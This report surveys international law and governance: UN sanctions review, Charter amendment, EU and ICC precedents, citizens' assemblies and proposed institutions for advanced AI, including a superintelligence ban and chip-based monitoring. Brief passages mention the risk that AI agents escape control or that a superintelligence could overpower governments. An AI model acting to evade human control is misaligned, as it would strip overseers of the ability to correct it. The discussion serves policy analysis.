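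The UN responded to such criticism by creating an Ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests from people on the al-Qaeda list. The United Nations (2024) counted 102 completed cases, in which the committee granted 71 requests and refused 31. The 70% success rate suggests that many listings were weak or out of date, although people with good cases may have been more likely to apply. The Ombudsperson can only make recommendations, and a committee member can refer one to the Security Council, where the veto applies. The European judges therefore still found that the UN procedure did not provide effective judicial protection.

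Regional courts can fill that gap only by weakening the supremacy of UN orders. If a European court may refuse to apply a UN order because the order violates basic rights, a government that controls its judges could have them use a similar excuse to protect a forbidden weapons laboratory. A single world court of review would avoid this problem, but it could not bind the Security Council without a change to the UN Charter.

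### Three routes

Governments could pursue these changes through the UN Charter, through a smaller treaty that grows stronger with time, or through orders from the Security Council.

| Route | Approval needed | Does it bind states that object? | Best precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter amendment | 129 of 193 members, including all five permanent members of the Council | Yes | Enlargement of the Security Council, 1965 |
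| Treaty among willing states | Each state that joins | No, though it may reach their citizens or companies | European Union, International Criminal Court |
| Security Council order | 9 of 15 Council members, with no veto | Yes | Resolution 1540, 2004 |

### Amending the Charter

Under Article 108 of the Charter, an amendment must first win the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly's members, or 129 of the 193. It takes effect for every member, including those that voted against it, once 129 members have ratified it under their own constitutional procedures. Those 129 must include all five permanent members of the Security Council.

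Any 65 members can therefore stop an amendment by refusing to ratify it, and the 65 least populous have about 1% of the world's people. The five permanent members are the greater obstacle, because all five must ratify. Even if each had an 80% chance of ratifying and decided independently, the chance that all five would ratify would be 33% (0.8⁵).

Article 109 allows a general conference to review the whole Charter. Under the United Nations' *Chapter XVIII*, two-thirds of the Assembly's members and any nine members of the Security Council can call the conference, and no state can veto that decision. But the conference's proposals need the same 129 ratifications, including those of all five permanent members. The Assembly considered the idea in 1955, as the Charter required, but no conference has ever met. One could still help set the agenda, since a permanent member could not prevent the discussion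 and would have to defend its veto in public.

The permanent members sometimes change their minds about Charter amendments. When the Assembly voted in December 1963 to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15, France and the Soviet Union voted against and Britain and the United States abstained. All five permanent members later ratified the change, which took effect in August 1965. According to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*, the other amendments, which took effect between 1965 and 1973, enlarged the Economic and Social Council and adjusted voting numbers. None of the amendments removed any member's veto. Compulsory jurisdiction or majority law-making would take far more power from the permanent members than the four extra Council seats did.

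### How Europe did it

The European Union's founders needed only six countries, not the whole world, to sign the Treaty of Rome in 1957. Judges later developed much of what now looks constitutional in EU law.

The first of these decisions came in 1963, after Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch transport company, had paid 8% duty on a chemical from West Germany. The duty had been 3% when the treaty banned increases. The European Court of Justice held that the company could rely on the treaty in a Dutch court, although three of the six member governments, including the Dutch, had argued against this. A year later, in a dispute over an Italian electricity bill, the court held that European law prevailed over national law.

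These rulings solved much of the problem of enforcement, because any company that lost money from a breach could now sue, and a government that ignored the result would be defying its own judges. The method suits trade especially well because an importer knows exactly how much duty it has paid, whereas people at risk from a secret laboratory may not know that it exists. Private lawsuits could help enforce a technology treaty only if inspectors published their findings or people inside the laboratories could complain safely.

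In 1974 Germany's constitutional court reserved the right to check European law against German basic rights for as long as Europe offered no equivalent protection. The European court was already developing its own protection of basic rights, and in 1986 the German judges agreed to stop routine checks. In Kadi's case, European judges later treated the UN much as the German judges had treated them. If the UN develops in the same way, resistance from regional courts could eventually make it fairer, though Kadi's 11 years suggest this could take a long time.

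Majority voting took hold more slowly than court rulings. France boycotted meetings for about seven months from mid-1965, partly to stop the planned expansion of majority voting. In practice, the compromise that ended the boycott let a government insist on unanimity when it had very important interests at stake. Majority voting became routine only after the members changed the treaty in the 1980s to complete the single market. Decisions on foreign policy and taxation still mostly require unanimity.

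European leaders then tried to call the result a constitution. Their 2004 treaty stated openly that European law had primacy, and all 25 members had to approve it. In 2005, 55% of French voters and 62% of Dutch voters rejected it. The Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, kept most of the practical changes but dropped the word "constitution" and moved the statement about primacy into an attached declaration. Voters may have been objecting to their own governments as much as to the text. Even so, people who had lived under European law for decades would not necessarily vote for it when it was called a constitution.

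The European route took about half a century, among neighbouring democracies that gained financially from membership. There may not be that much time to restrain a dangerous technology, and members of a club formed to do so would gain less. Supporters of a framework convention on AI hope to start as Europe did, with a modest treaty that later agreements strengthen.

### A court that reaches outsiders

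A treaty among willing states can apply to people whose governments never joined it. Governments adopted the statute of the International Criminal Court in 1998 by 120 votes to 7, and the court needed only 60 ratifications to begin work. The United States, Russia and China have stayed out, but the court can try a citizen of any country for crimes committed in a member's territory. On that basis, it has issued arrest warrants for Vladimir Putin and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

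The International Criminal Court has no police. Tajikistan, a member, let Putin visit in 2025 without arresting him, and the court criticised it for this in March 2026. In November Tajikistan began to leave.

Tajikistan was the fourth country to announce its withdrawal from the International Criminal Court since July 2026, when the United States started a campaign to "dismantle" the court. The Express Tribune's *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026) lists the others as Chad, Venezuela and Nauru. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger had already announced their departure in 2025, calling the court an instrument of neocolonial repression. Tajikistan also had its own quarrel with the court, so American pressure may not explain its decision. Withdrawal takes a year, and if all seven countries complete it, membership will fall from 125 to 118.

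JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026) points out that only the member states can dissolve the court. Washington can still make the court's work harder. In August it sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, largely cutting them off from the American financial system. DW's *Why the US is going after the International Criminal Court* (2026) reports fears that companies outside the United States will also refuse to deal with the court, to protect their American business. The court has replaced Microsoft's office software with an open-source German alternative.

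Most members have stayed so far, and Hungary reversed its decision to leave, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU Should Build on Hungary’s Recommitment to ICC* (2026). A departing state must still cooperate with investigations that began while it was a member, as The Brussels Times' *EU warns of justice setback as Tajikistan withdraws from ICC* notes. Any court that tried to judge the leaders of an American or Chinese AI project should expect similar pressure, and would be wise to arrange its own banking, software and computing before opening a case.

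### Orders from the Security Council

The Security Council can make law much faster than a treaty conference because states don't have to ratify its binding resolutions. It passed Resolution 1540 unanimously in 2004, a few months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted selling nuclear technology abroad. The resolution requires every UN member to make it a crime for non-state groups to acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members must also secure dangerous materials and control their export.

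The resolution relies on national authorities to carry it out. A committee collects reports and matches countries that need help with others that can provide it, but the resolution sets no penalty for states that do nothing. Nearly every state has reported at least once. But guarding a laboratory is harder than reporting that a law exists, and many poorer countries lack the money and staff for it.

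All five permanent members could support Resolution 1540 because it did not restrict their own arsenals. A similar order could require every country to stop terrorists from building a mirror bacterium or stealing the weights of a dangerous AI model. It would do much less to constrain the main developers. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation that is not acting under a state's lawful authority. If a new order copied that definition, it would not cover an AI company with a government licence.

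The Council could drop the exemption, but the United States or China would probably veto this to protect its own companies. A permanent member might agree if it had already imposed the same limits at home and wanted its rivals to face them too. Security Council legislation therefore looks most useful for spreading a rule to other countries after the leading powers have accepted it.

### When a major power stops cooperating

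The WTO once had something close to compulsory jurisdiction. A member that lost a case could not block the ruling, because the members adopted it unless every one of them, including the winner, objected. The loser could appeal legal questions to a seven-member Appellate Body, whose decision was final.

By contrast, a single objection could block the appointment of members to the WTO's Appellate Body. American governments of both parties accused the body of exceeding its powers and refused to fill vacancies, and since December 2019 it has had too few members to hear an appeal. In February 2026, 130 countries asked to start filling the seats. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States blocked the request and, on the same day, appealed to the empty body against a ruling on US tax credits. *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body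 Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026) reports that by September the United States had blocked the appointments for the 100th time.

A government that loses a WTO dispute can now stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing "into the void". The WTO's legal director had counted 25 such appeals by September 2026, four of them in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). But the system has not collapsed. Members had brought 55 new cases by October despite the paralysis, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). In November, Brazil asked for a panel on American duties.

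Other members have also built a partial replacement, an interim arrangement set up in 2020 under which participants hear each other's appeals using a pool of ten arbitrators. The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* puts the arrangement's membership at 62, covering 60.4% of world trade. It preserves law among the members that want it, including China, Japan, Britain and the European Union, but the United States, whose refusal caused the problem, does not take part.

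Some of the damage came from a design fault that a new court could avoid. The General Assembly and the Security Council elect ICJ judges by majority, without a veto, so no single country can block appointments until the court has no judges. But a country that could not block appointments to a new court might leave it.

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 organisations, 31 of them in the UN system. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) describes the organisations as contrary to American interests or sovereignty. They include the UN's climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, according to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies*. A suspicious government can therefore leave even a purely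 advisory body like the panel.

The American withdrawal from the World Health Organization was also due to take effect that month. The United States provided about 18% of the organisation's funding, according to BusinessDay. In September the United States left a Council of Europe group whose members review each other's efforts against corruption. Only Russia and Belarus had left it before, according to *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (Lee, 2026).

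The United States has kept its seat on the Security Council. A later president could rejoin the other bodies, as President Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021. But other governments now have to allow for American policy changing every four years, and they may hesitate to give up a weapon or slow an industry in return for an American promise.

### A parliament for the UN

Even if governments agreed to all these changes, the people living under the new law would have had little say. In the interview *Discourse Theory and International Law* (von Bogdandy and Habermas, 2013), Habermas explains that elections at home are not enough because each citizen can vote on only one government, while the decisions of an international body reflect what all its members' governments want. He proposes that states and the world's citizens should found the world organisation together, and that a parliament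 with limited powers should represent the citizens.

Since 2007 an international campaign has called for a UN Parliamentary Assembly as a modest first version of a world parliament. The General Assembly could probably create one as a subsidiary body under Article 22 of the Charter, without a Charter amendment or the risk of a Security Council veto. National parliaments would send some of their own members at first, and direct elections could follow. The European Parliament developed similarly. It began in 1952 as an assembly of 78 national legislators, held its first direct elections in 1979 and gained an equal say with the Council of Ministers over some laws only in 1993.

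Seats in a global legislature would be hard to divide. India has about 3,700 times as many people as Iceland, so allotting seats in proportion to population would leave Iceland with almost none. One compromise allots seats by the square root of population, which would give India about 61 times as many as Iceland. An Icelander's vote would then count about 61 times as much as an Indian's, which many Indians would find hard to accept.

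Not every member of a UN parliament would have won a free election. Some would be legislators from one-party states, whose governments could tell them how to vote. Since the General Assembly cannot give a subsidiary body more power than it has itself, the parliament could advise and question officials but could not make binding law. It would improve accountability somewhat, mainly by giving opposition parties a voice at the UN, but a parliament that could outvote a government would need a Charter amendment.

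### Choosing citizens by lottery

Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose ordinary people by lottery instead of election, roughly matching the population, and give them time to question experts and agree on recommendations. Dryzek and colleagues propose a global assembly on genome editing, with at least 100 members. They argue that technologies that may change what it means to be human are a global concern, much as human rights are. They also argue that public deliberation would make rules about these technologies more legitimate and more effective.

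An assembly of 100 can include many kinds of people but not many countries. If everyone in the world had an equal chance of selection, the assembly would have about 18 Indians and 17 Chinese, and only a 12% chance of including at least one Swede. With 1,000 members, that chance would rise to about 73%. Members would therefore have to speak as human beings considering a shared problem, not as delegates of their countries. This could help with embryo editing, where experts and people at startups have careers at stake. But a country that allows the practice would have no obligation to follow an assembly that might not include any of its citizens.

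National experience suggests that such assemblies have influence when a government has promised to act. An Irish citizens' assembly recommended legalising abortion, parliament held a referendum, and 66% of voters agreed in 2018. French President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention unfiltered, but his government later dropped or weakened many of them. A global assembly of 100 people presented a declaration at the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, but no government had promised to act on it. Connected by Data's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* suggests attaching assemblies to existing events, for example by having citizens review the results of AI summits and scientific reports. This would at least let citizens question officials.

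The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposed a much larger process for AI in August 2026. It has three stages, which could overlap:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. AI models combine the answers into a draft constitution within months.
2. People discuss and correct the draft with each other online, with AI systems running the meetings.
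3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A global assembly then approves, changes or replaces the text.

Landemore would start with the companies because no government can reach as many people as quickly. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users in February 2026. There are smaller precedents. Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss bullying in virtual reality, and Anthropic had an AI system interview nearly 81,000 of its users in one week in 2025.

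A consultation could reach many people without representing the world's population. People without internet access could not take part, and OpenAI, Google and Meta do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, which has about a sixth of the world's people. Chinese companies could run their own consultation, but under state censorship. The models that combined the answers could also distort them. Landemore cites The Economist's comparison of 25 models with surveys from 88 countries, in which the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. She suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of their disagreements, though the same few companies would still control them. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, thinks democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI.

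The companies would also have a conflict of interest, since they would be asking the public how far to limit their own products. An independent body could reduce this conflict by writing the questions, publishing the answers and letting other researchers repeat the analysis.

Landemore compares her constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades although no court could enforce it. She does not expect it to bind states as a treaty does. She does expect countries that refuse to join to lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips and computing power. Those penalties would have to come from the governments and companies that control such resources, most of which are in the United States. A global consultation could give them a better-founded rule to enforce, but American voters and legislators would still have the most influence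 over whether they enforced it.

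## International institutions proposed for advanced AI

A worldwide consultation on AI would need an institution to act on the answers. The United Nations created two bodies for AI in August 2025, but neither can make a rule or stop a developer. Governments and researchers have proposed several stronger institutions, and the strongest would ban superintelligence.

### What the UN already has

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance without a vote. Its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets out their mandates.

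The panel's 40 members serve for three years as individuals, not as delegates of their governments, and no more than two can share a nationality or affiliation. Each year they summarise existing research in a report that has to be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", so they can describe a danger but not tell a government what to do about it. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days, where governments, companies and campaigners discuss the panel's report. Its two chairs then write a non-binding summary.

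Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI. The Secretary-General has to support both from existing resources, though governments and companies can add voluntary contributions. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman worked for the UN advisory body whose 2024 report led to both. In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), he recalls that when governments discussed the matter at a UN summit in 2024, there was no appetite for anything ambitious and no money for it.

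The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said AI's abilities were outpacing scientific understanding and governments' capacity to adapt (United Nations, 2026). The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous ones. It also estimated that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15% (UN News, *‘The science is here’*, 2026).

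A week later, delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva. Guterres used it to announce a child safety pledge, a Global Fund for AI and other initiatives (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). According to the AI research institute Mila, the panel's first full report is due in 2027, and the second Dialogue will take place in New York that May. An annual meeting is a slow way to keep up with AI. Within five months of the Geneva meeting, Amodei had called for a slowdown and two companies had found weaknesses in the internet's cryptography.

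Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, helped secure the creation of both bodies. He expects the UN to change little in the short run because the first scheduled chance to strengthen the bodies is a review in 2027 or 2028 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggests that the UN concentrate on problems no country can handle alone, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them.

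### Four stronger proposals

The proposals below run from weakest to strongest. Trager's standards body would fall between the first two, since it would enforce its rules through trade but would not need a treaty.

| Proposal | Who makes the rules | Who checks | Who enforces | Who may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish and Norwegian call | Companies and governments, perhaps later a new institution | Independent evaluators | Nobody named | Any country or company |
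| UN framework convention | Member states, mostly in later agreements | Whatever body those agreements create | Mainly the members | Any state, by not joining or by rejecting a later agreement |
| Inspection agency | Member states, through a treaty | The agency's inspectors | Members or the Security Council | States that stay out or leave |
| Ban on superintelligence | A council led by the United States and China | Inspectors and national intelligence agencies | Members, with sanctions and possibly stronger measures | In law, any outsider, but members would try to stop it |

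### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, the day before world leaders began their speeches at the UN, the office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a one-page statement with 22 signatures. The signatures come from 20 countries and the European Commission, with both the president and prime minister signing for Finland. The countries include Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, India, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea were not on the list, though it remained open to them.

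The signatories make three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should develop common standards, report serious incidents to one another and help every region to get trustworthy evaluations.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

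*Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes the statement as a call for binding oversight. However, the word "binding" does not appear in the statement, and the signatories promise only to explore an institution. They also leave open what governments should do once they have convened over a dangerous model. Still, the signatories have more leverage than their lack of frontier developers suggests, because the Netherlands and Germany supply essential chip-making equipment.

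### Singapore's framework convention

Five days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that governments should explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a treaty that sets out principles, establishes regular meetings and a permanent staff, and leaves the difficult limits to later agreements, usually called protocols, which each member can accept or reject.

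Agreeing a framework convention first and adding binding limits later worked quickly for ozone and slowly for climate. Governments signed the ozone convention, which limited no chemicals, in March 1985 and agreed limits in the Montreal Protocol 30 months later. They signed the climate convention in 1992, but its first protocol with binding limits took effect only in 2005, without the United States. Substitute chemicals helped the ozone negotiators, but AI negotiators have no substitute to offer a country that wants the most capable model.

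The Indian Express opinion column *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* gives a closer precedent in the UN's work on the security of computer networks. Experts first met on the subject in 2004 and produced 11 norms in 2015, all of which are still voluntary. To avoid a repeat, the columnist would make four duties mandatory from the start: independent testing of models above a computing threshold, prompt reports of serious incidents, advance notice of large training runs, and a proven ability to suspend a system that behaves dangerously. These would make a sensible first protocol, since none requires a developer to stop research.

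Balakrishnan did not ask for a halt because he thought the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake made it too late for one. He also wanted every state, not just those with the best models, to have a meaningful part in the arrangement. But in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the climate convention, so a similar treaty for AI would probably begin without the country that matters most.

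### An agency like the nuclear inspectorate

Balakrishnan also mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. So did António Guterres in 2023, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Nuclear inspection has four steps:

1. A state declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it.
2. Inspectors visit, weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras behind.
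3. They compare what they find with what the state declared.
4. If the figures don't match and the state can't explain why, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council.

Under an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, states would declare their large data centres and the chips inside them, and inspectors would check whether the owners were using them as declared. Member states could decide by treaty which models are too dangerous, so the agency would not need that power itself. The agency could open before the treaty was signed, as the IAEA did in 1957, 11 years before governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty that gave it most of its present inspection work.

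The nuclear system also rests on a bargain, in which countries that give up weapons get help with peaceful nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, one of which proposes a similar bargain called "Chips for Peace". Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely and jointly withhold chips from countries that stayed out.

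In another work in the review, Boudreaux and colleagues explain why such a bargain may be premature. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because it seemed to lock in an American lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. The United States and China have no comparable shared idea of a stable balance in AI. If an agency were set up while one of them was ahead, the other would see it as a way to preserve that lead.

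### A treaty to ban superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026 that testing and export controls are not enough, because nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than people. He wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement. Each member would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence on its territory. Members could use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against outsiders.

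Miotti is encouraged that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but nine countries have them. He fears that a single superintelligence could overpower every government. If so, a ban that did not stop nine countries from building one would have failed completely.

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a council that would start with only the United States and China and could admit other powerful states later. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before somebody else caught up, so the two would have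 to bring in or restrain everyone else.

The main limit is on the computing used to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations):

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed training limit. People could still use existing models. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Members would also forbid research into better training methods, because developers could otherwise keep improving their models without using more computing power.

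The halt might last decades, until researchers could show they knew how to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues defend the halt by arguing that even a 10% chance of extinction, a figure they attribute to many experts, is far more than governments accept from nuclear power or anything else. They concede that the plan gives up useful technology and the United States' lead, and creates powers a government could abuse. They also say the political will for the plan does not exist, and suggest building up to it in stages.

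The proposed halt was meant to begin before AI could do much AI research, but AI now does a growing share of the research at leading developers. A trained model that can improve its successors is dangerous even if nobody trains a bigger one, so inspectors would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them, which is much more intrusive. A treaty signed today would probably need some controls on use from the beginning.

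### Counting chips

Any such agreement needs a way to identify violators. Most proposals start with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a worldwide register that would record each chip's path from the factory to its owner. Sellers would check their customers much as banks do, and later checks would confirm that a chip was still where it should be. Engineers could also build limits into the hardware. A chip might stop after a set number of operations until its owner got a new licence, or connect only to a fixed set of other chips. Not all of this hardware is ready for use, and none of it would help with the millions of chips already sold.

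Finding those older chips would take tax and customs records, electricity bills, informers and spies. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of chips inspectors miss, not the share. If an H100 does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half its theoretical maximum at low precision, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP (a hundred times their ceiling) would take about 11,600 chips running for 100 days. That is less than 2% of the 660,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, so a register that listed 98% of those chips could still miss enough to train a forbidden model.

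The 16-chip allowance leaves a smaller gap. Sixteen H100s could do 10²² FLOP in about a week, so for small clusters the approval requirement would rely largely on operators' honesty. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take the same chips about two years, but eight such clusters working together could do it in about 90 days if the links between them caused no delay. In practice the links would slow them down, because chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly. However, engineers keep finding ways to make sites communicate less often, and inspectors would have trouble noticing eight small clusters in different cities.

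Better methods widen both gaps. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take a ninth as much in two years, and a single group of 16 chips could do it in 80 days. Progress can also come in jumps, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of seven.

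Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts revise the threshold regularly. For example, if a model matched the abilities of an earlier one with half the computing, the experts could halve the threshold. Lowering it keeps the rule up to date but requires monitoring ever smaller computers. Scher and colleagues fear that home computers would eventually become dangerous, and think that monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible. This is their main reason for wanting to restrict research.

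### Watching data centres and questioning developers

Large data centres are hard to hide. They use as much electricity as a small city, and Miotti notes that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. But satellite images don't show whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

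To distinguish permitted runs from forbidden ones, Scher and colleagues would first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, and later replace some of the visits with tamper-resistant devices on the chips themselves. The inspectors would see some of the world's most valuable trade secrets, and a government might reasonably suspect them of passing these on. If the monitoring were too coarse, a developer could hide a forbidden run among thousands of permitted ones.

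Inspectors can also question people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough to interview and to provide with protected channels for whistleblowing. An engineer may reveal a project that satellites could not detect. Interviews and whistleblowing work best where people can speak freely. Staff on a secret state project may believe in the work or fear prison, as staff in the Soviet biological weapons programme did. And if AI systems take over most of the research, a secret project will need fewer people who could talk.

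| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who bought new chips and how many | Smuggled or older chips, and several small groups working together |
| Satellites and power records | Where the large data centres are | What the computers are doing, and small sites |
| Inspectors and devices on site | Whether chips are training a new model or running an old one | Undeclared sites and forbidden work disguised as permitted work |
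| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret research and new methods | Loyal or frightened staff, and research done by AI |

No single method would be enough, but a violator would have to evade all of them. If four methods each had an independent 40% chance of catching a secret project, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 87% (1 − 0.6⁴). Real methods are less independent, because a government willing to deceive inspectors will also intimidate engineers. Even so, a treaty needs only enough detection to make cheating not worth the risk, given the penalty.

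### How far chips resemble uranium

The comparison between AI and uranium is most accurate for the supply chain. Both depend on expensive equipment from a few suppliers and on large industrial sites. Inspectors could check the chips that AI runs on, which weakens the usual objection that AI is impossible to inspect because it is software.

The analogy between controlling nuclear weapons and controlling AI fails in at least three ways. First, the number of chips needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, while physics keeps the amount of uranium needed for a bomb roughly stable. Inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as enough for one bomb. Second, a data centre can switch from permitted to forbidden work almost instantly with a new set of instructions, whereas a country that wants to turn reactor fuel into weapons material has to enrich it further, which gives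 inspectors some time to notice. Third, anyone who steals a model's weights can make unlimited copies, which a thief can't do with a bomb.

Hatz's review adds that AI is useful throughout the economy and that private companies lead its development, so inspections would disrupt far more ordinary business than nuclear inspections do. She thinks the analogy is still worth making, partly because it is useful to learn that a nuclear method would not work for AI. On that basis, the analogy is a stronger argument for tracking chips now than for expecting chip tracking to work for decades.

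### What Washington says

Trump addressed the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, the day after the Finnish and Norwegian call. According to The Indian Express, he announced that the United States would start calling AI "super intelligence", promised not to stifle a technology bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and compared people who worry about it to those who warn about climate change.

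China's president, Xi Jinping, visited the White House two days later. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) quotes Trump's social media post from before the talks. Trump said both he and China wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Justice Department. American prosecutors can charge a company that breaks American law, but they offer little protection to people in other countries.

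Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says the results fell short of a major breakthrough but reports that analysts valued the new working groups.

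Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been more cautious than Trump. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November he said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

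Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. That goes further than the two countries' 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, or which military actions count as major.

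### What Beijing says

Chinese leaders speak much more warmly about international governance. In 2023 Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that supported discussing an international AI institution within the UN. In 2024 China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries use AI, a few months after the United States sponsored one on safe AI. In July 2025 China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization. At a conference in Shanghai a year later, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, according to Asia Times (2026).

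After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and that, as the leading AI powers, they needed to work together to improve AI governance (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). At the White House in September, Xi said both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. According to the Chinese account of the talks, he also offered to work with Trump against the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

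Trump was therefore wrong to suggest that the two governments say the same thing, but he may have been right about what they are willing to do. In the published accounts of these meetings, Xi proposed neither limits on training nor inspections, and his foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal for a slowdown. Balakrishnan suggested at a New York event that one reason is that China missed the Industrial Revolution, suffered more than a century of humiliation as a result and does not intend to miss the AI revolution. China's organisation would give poorer countries more access to AI, which many of them want more than restraint. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) lists a G7 summit, the UN's Geneva meetings and China's Shanghai conference within about six weeks, so countries can now choose among several rival forums.

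### "Outsourcing sovereignty"

Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* attacks the employees' letter of July 2026, but its objections apply to all the stronger proposals. The article argues that AI gives off no gas that satellites could detect and that inspectors could not check companies across a vast authoritarian country, so an agreement with China would slow only the United States. It also likens a committee with the power to decide how fast AI could progress to Soviet commissars, and argues that the leading companies would probably write rules their smaller competitors could not meet.

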